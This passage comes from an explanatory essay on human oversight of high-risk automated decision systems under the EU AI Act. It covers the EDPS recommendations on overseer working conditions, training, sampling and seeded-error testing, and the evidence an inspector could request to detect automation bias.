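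Defenders of human oversight can reply that a named person with real authority gives those affected someone to appeal to. Sarah Meredith, who was on the British liver transplant list, had no such person, who could at least have listened to her case and given reasons. When an organisation relies on contract or consent to make a decision automatically, the GDPR gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. Under the AI Act, people can ask a deployer to explain the role of an Annex III system in a decision that seriously affects them.

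But the overseer in Article 14 need not be that person. The article does not require the deployer to tell anyone the overseer's name or to let the overseer hear complaints. Appeals also help only people who know that something went wrong and have the energy to pursue it. If a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 10% of them appeal and half of those succeed, 950 wrongful refusals remain. The argument for having an appeals officer is a good one, but it does not answer Green's objection to adopting a faulty system in the first place.

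### The Supervisor's recommendations

Most of the EDPS's recommendations concern overseers' working conditions. Overseers need stable jobs, enough time for each case and freedom to overrule the system without fear of punishment. Better screens would not have solved the oversight problems in Poland's employment service or Australia's Robodebt scheme. Between 2014 and 2019, the Polish service used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into groups that received different amounts of help. Its advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. Under Robodebt, officials had to review automated demands for welfare repayments, but targets rewarded the number of demands, and many officials processed them without proper checks.

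Training for overseers should include examples of the system's failures and explain which mistakes matter most. A missed cancer, for instance, is usually worse than an unnecessary second scan. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced failures during training showed less automation bias later. Overseers also need criteria for judging decisions that have no clear right answer. When there is time, they can record their own view before they see the system's.

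The EDPS recommends models that people can understand directly, such as short sets of rules, over complex models with explanations attached. It cites a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. A clear interface therefore does not guarantee good decisions, and the organisation has to test it with wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

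When a system makes too many decisions for people to check them all, the EDPS accepts sampling, with more checks on risky or uncertain cases. The sample also has to represent different groups. If 100 of 10,000 decisions concern people with a particular disability, a random 5% sample will include only about five of them, too few to reveal anything but extreme bias. Reviewers could instead check all 100 and choose the other 400 from the remaining decisions. Sampling still usually finds a mistake only after the decision has taken effect.

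The EDPS also describes airport software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. This is seeded-error testing with feedback, which both measures screeners' performance and keeps them alert. For the organisation as a whole, the EDPS reports Laux's idea of "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers can be biased or self-interested. Organisations would publish their reasons for using a system and the results of tests on its overseers, rotate those overseers and let affected people sue. These safeguards may still fail if the whole organisation shares the bias, as when a bank's staff believe that their job is to protect its profits.

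### What an inspector could demand

Eduverse's text of the Act requires providers to show, when an authority gives reasons for asking, that a high-risk system meets the requirements. Deployers must cooperate with authorities. The Act does not prescribe a particular test of oversight, but an inspector could reasonably ask for the following evidence.

| Evidence | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The provider's tests of the interface with realistic users and planted errors | Whether trained people can catch wrong outputs, and how many good ones they reject |
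| A demonstration of the stop function | Whether the system halts safely, and how long that takes |
| Staffing records and the times when overseers open and close cases | Whether anyone has time to read the files |
| Overseers' first judgements, the system's outputs and the final decisions | Whether people change their minds to match the system |
| Approval rates just above and below a cut-off | Whether a score is deciding cases that people sign |
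| Written powers to overrule, and how managers treated staff who used them | Whether the authority is real |
| Complaints, reversals and outcomes for different groups | Which errors the overseers missed |

One suspicious decision will rarely prove automation bias, because a person may also approve a wrong recommendation due to a misleading file or an honest mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier think that expert review of the working conditions and records will usually be more practical than recreating the decision as an experiment. If a file takes two minutes to read and an overseer closes half of all cases within five seconds, an expert can conclude that the overseer did not review those cases properly, without knowing what the overseer was thinking.

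The inspector also needs a standard for what counts as an error. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, the provider requires the selection rate for minority groups to be at least 80% of the best-performing group's rate. If an employer interviews four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which falls below the minimum. Interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the employer may reasonably doubt that such small numbers show unfairness. The provider's threshold also doesn't settle whether the result is lawful, because that depends on EU discrimination law.

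Deployers may delete logs before anyone needs them as evidence. They must keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. The main study of VioGén followed women for ten months, and Allegheny County's tool predicts outcomes over two years. A police force that deleted its logs after six months could not compare many of its officers' decisions with what happened later. Inspectors should therefore ask early how long the harm usually takes to appear and whether the organisation keeps its records for longer than that. The logs may also omit what the overseer saw on the screen and why they agreed with the system, so the deployer may need to record these separately.

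An inspector who finds weak oversight then has to work out whether the provider or the deployer is responsible. Planting the same errors in the provider's realistic tests and in the deployer's office would help. If overseers catch 70% of the errors in the tests but only 25% in the office, the inspector should look first at workload, training and pressure from managers. If they catch 25% in both, the design is the more likely cause, and the provider will find it hard to argue that anyone can oversee the system effectively.
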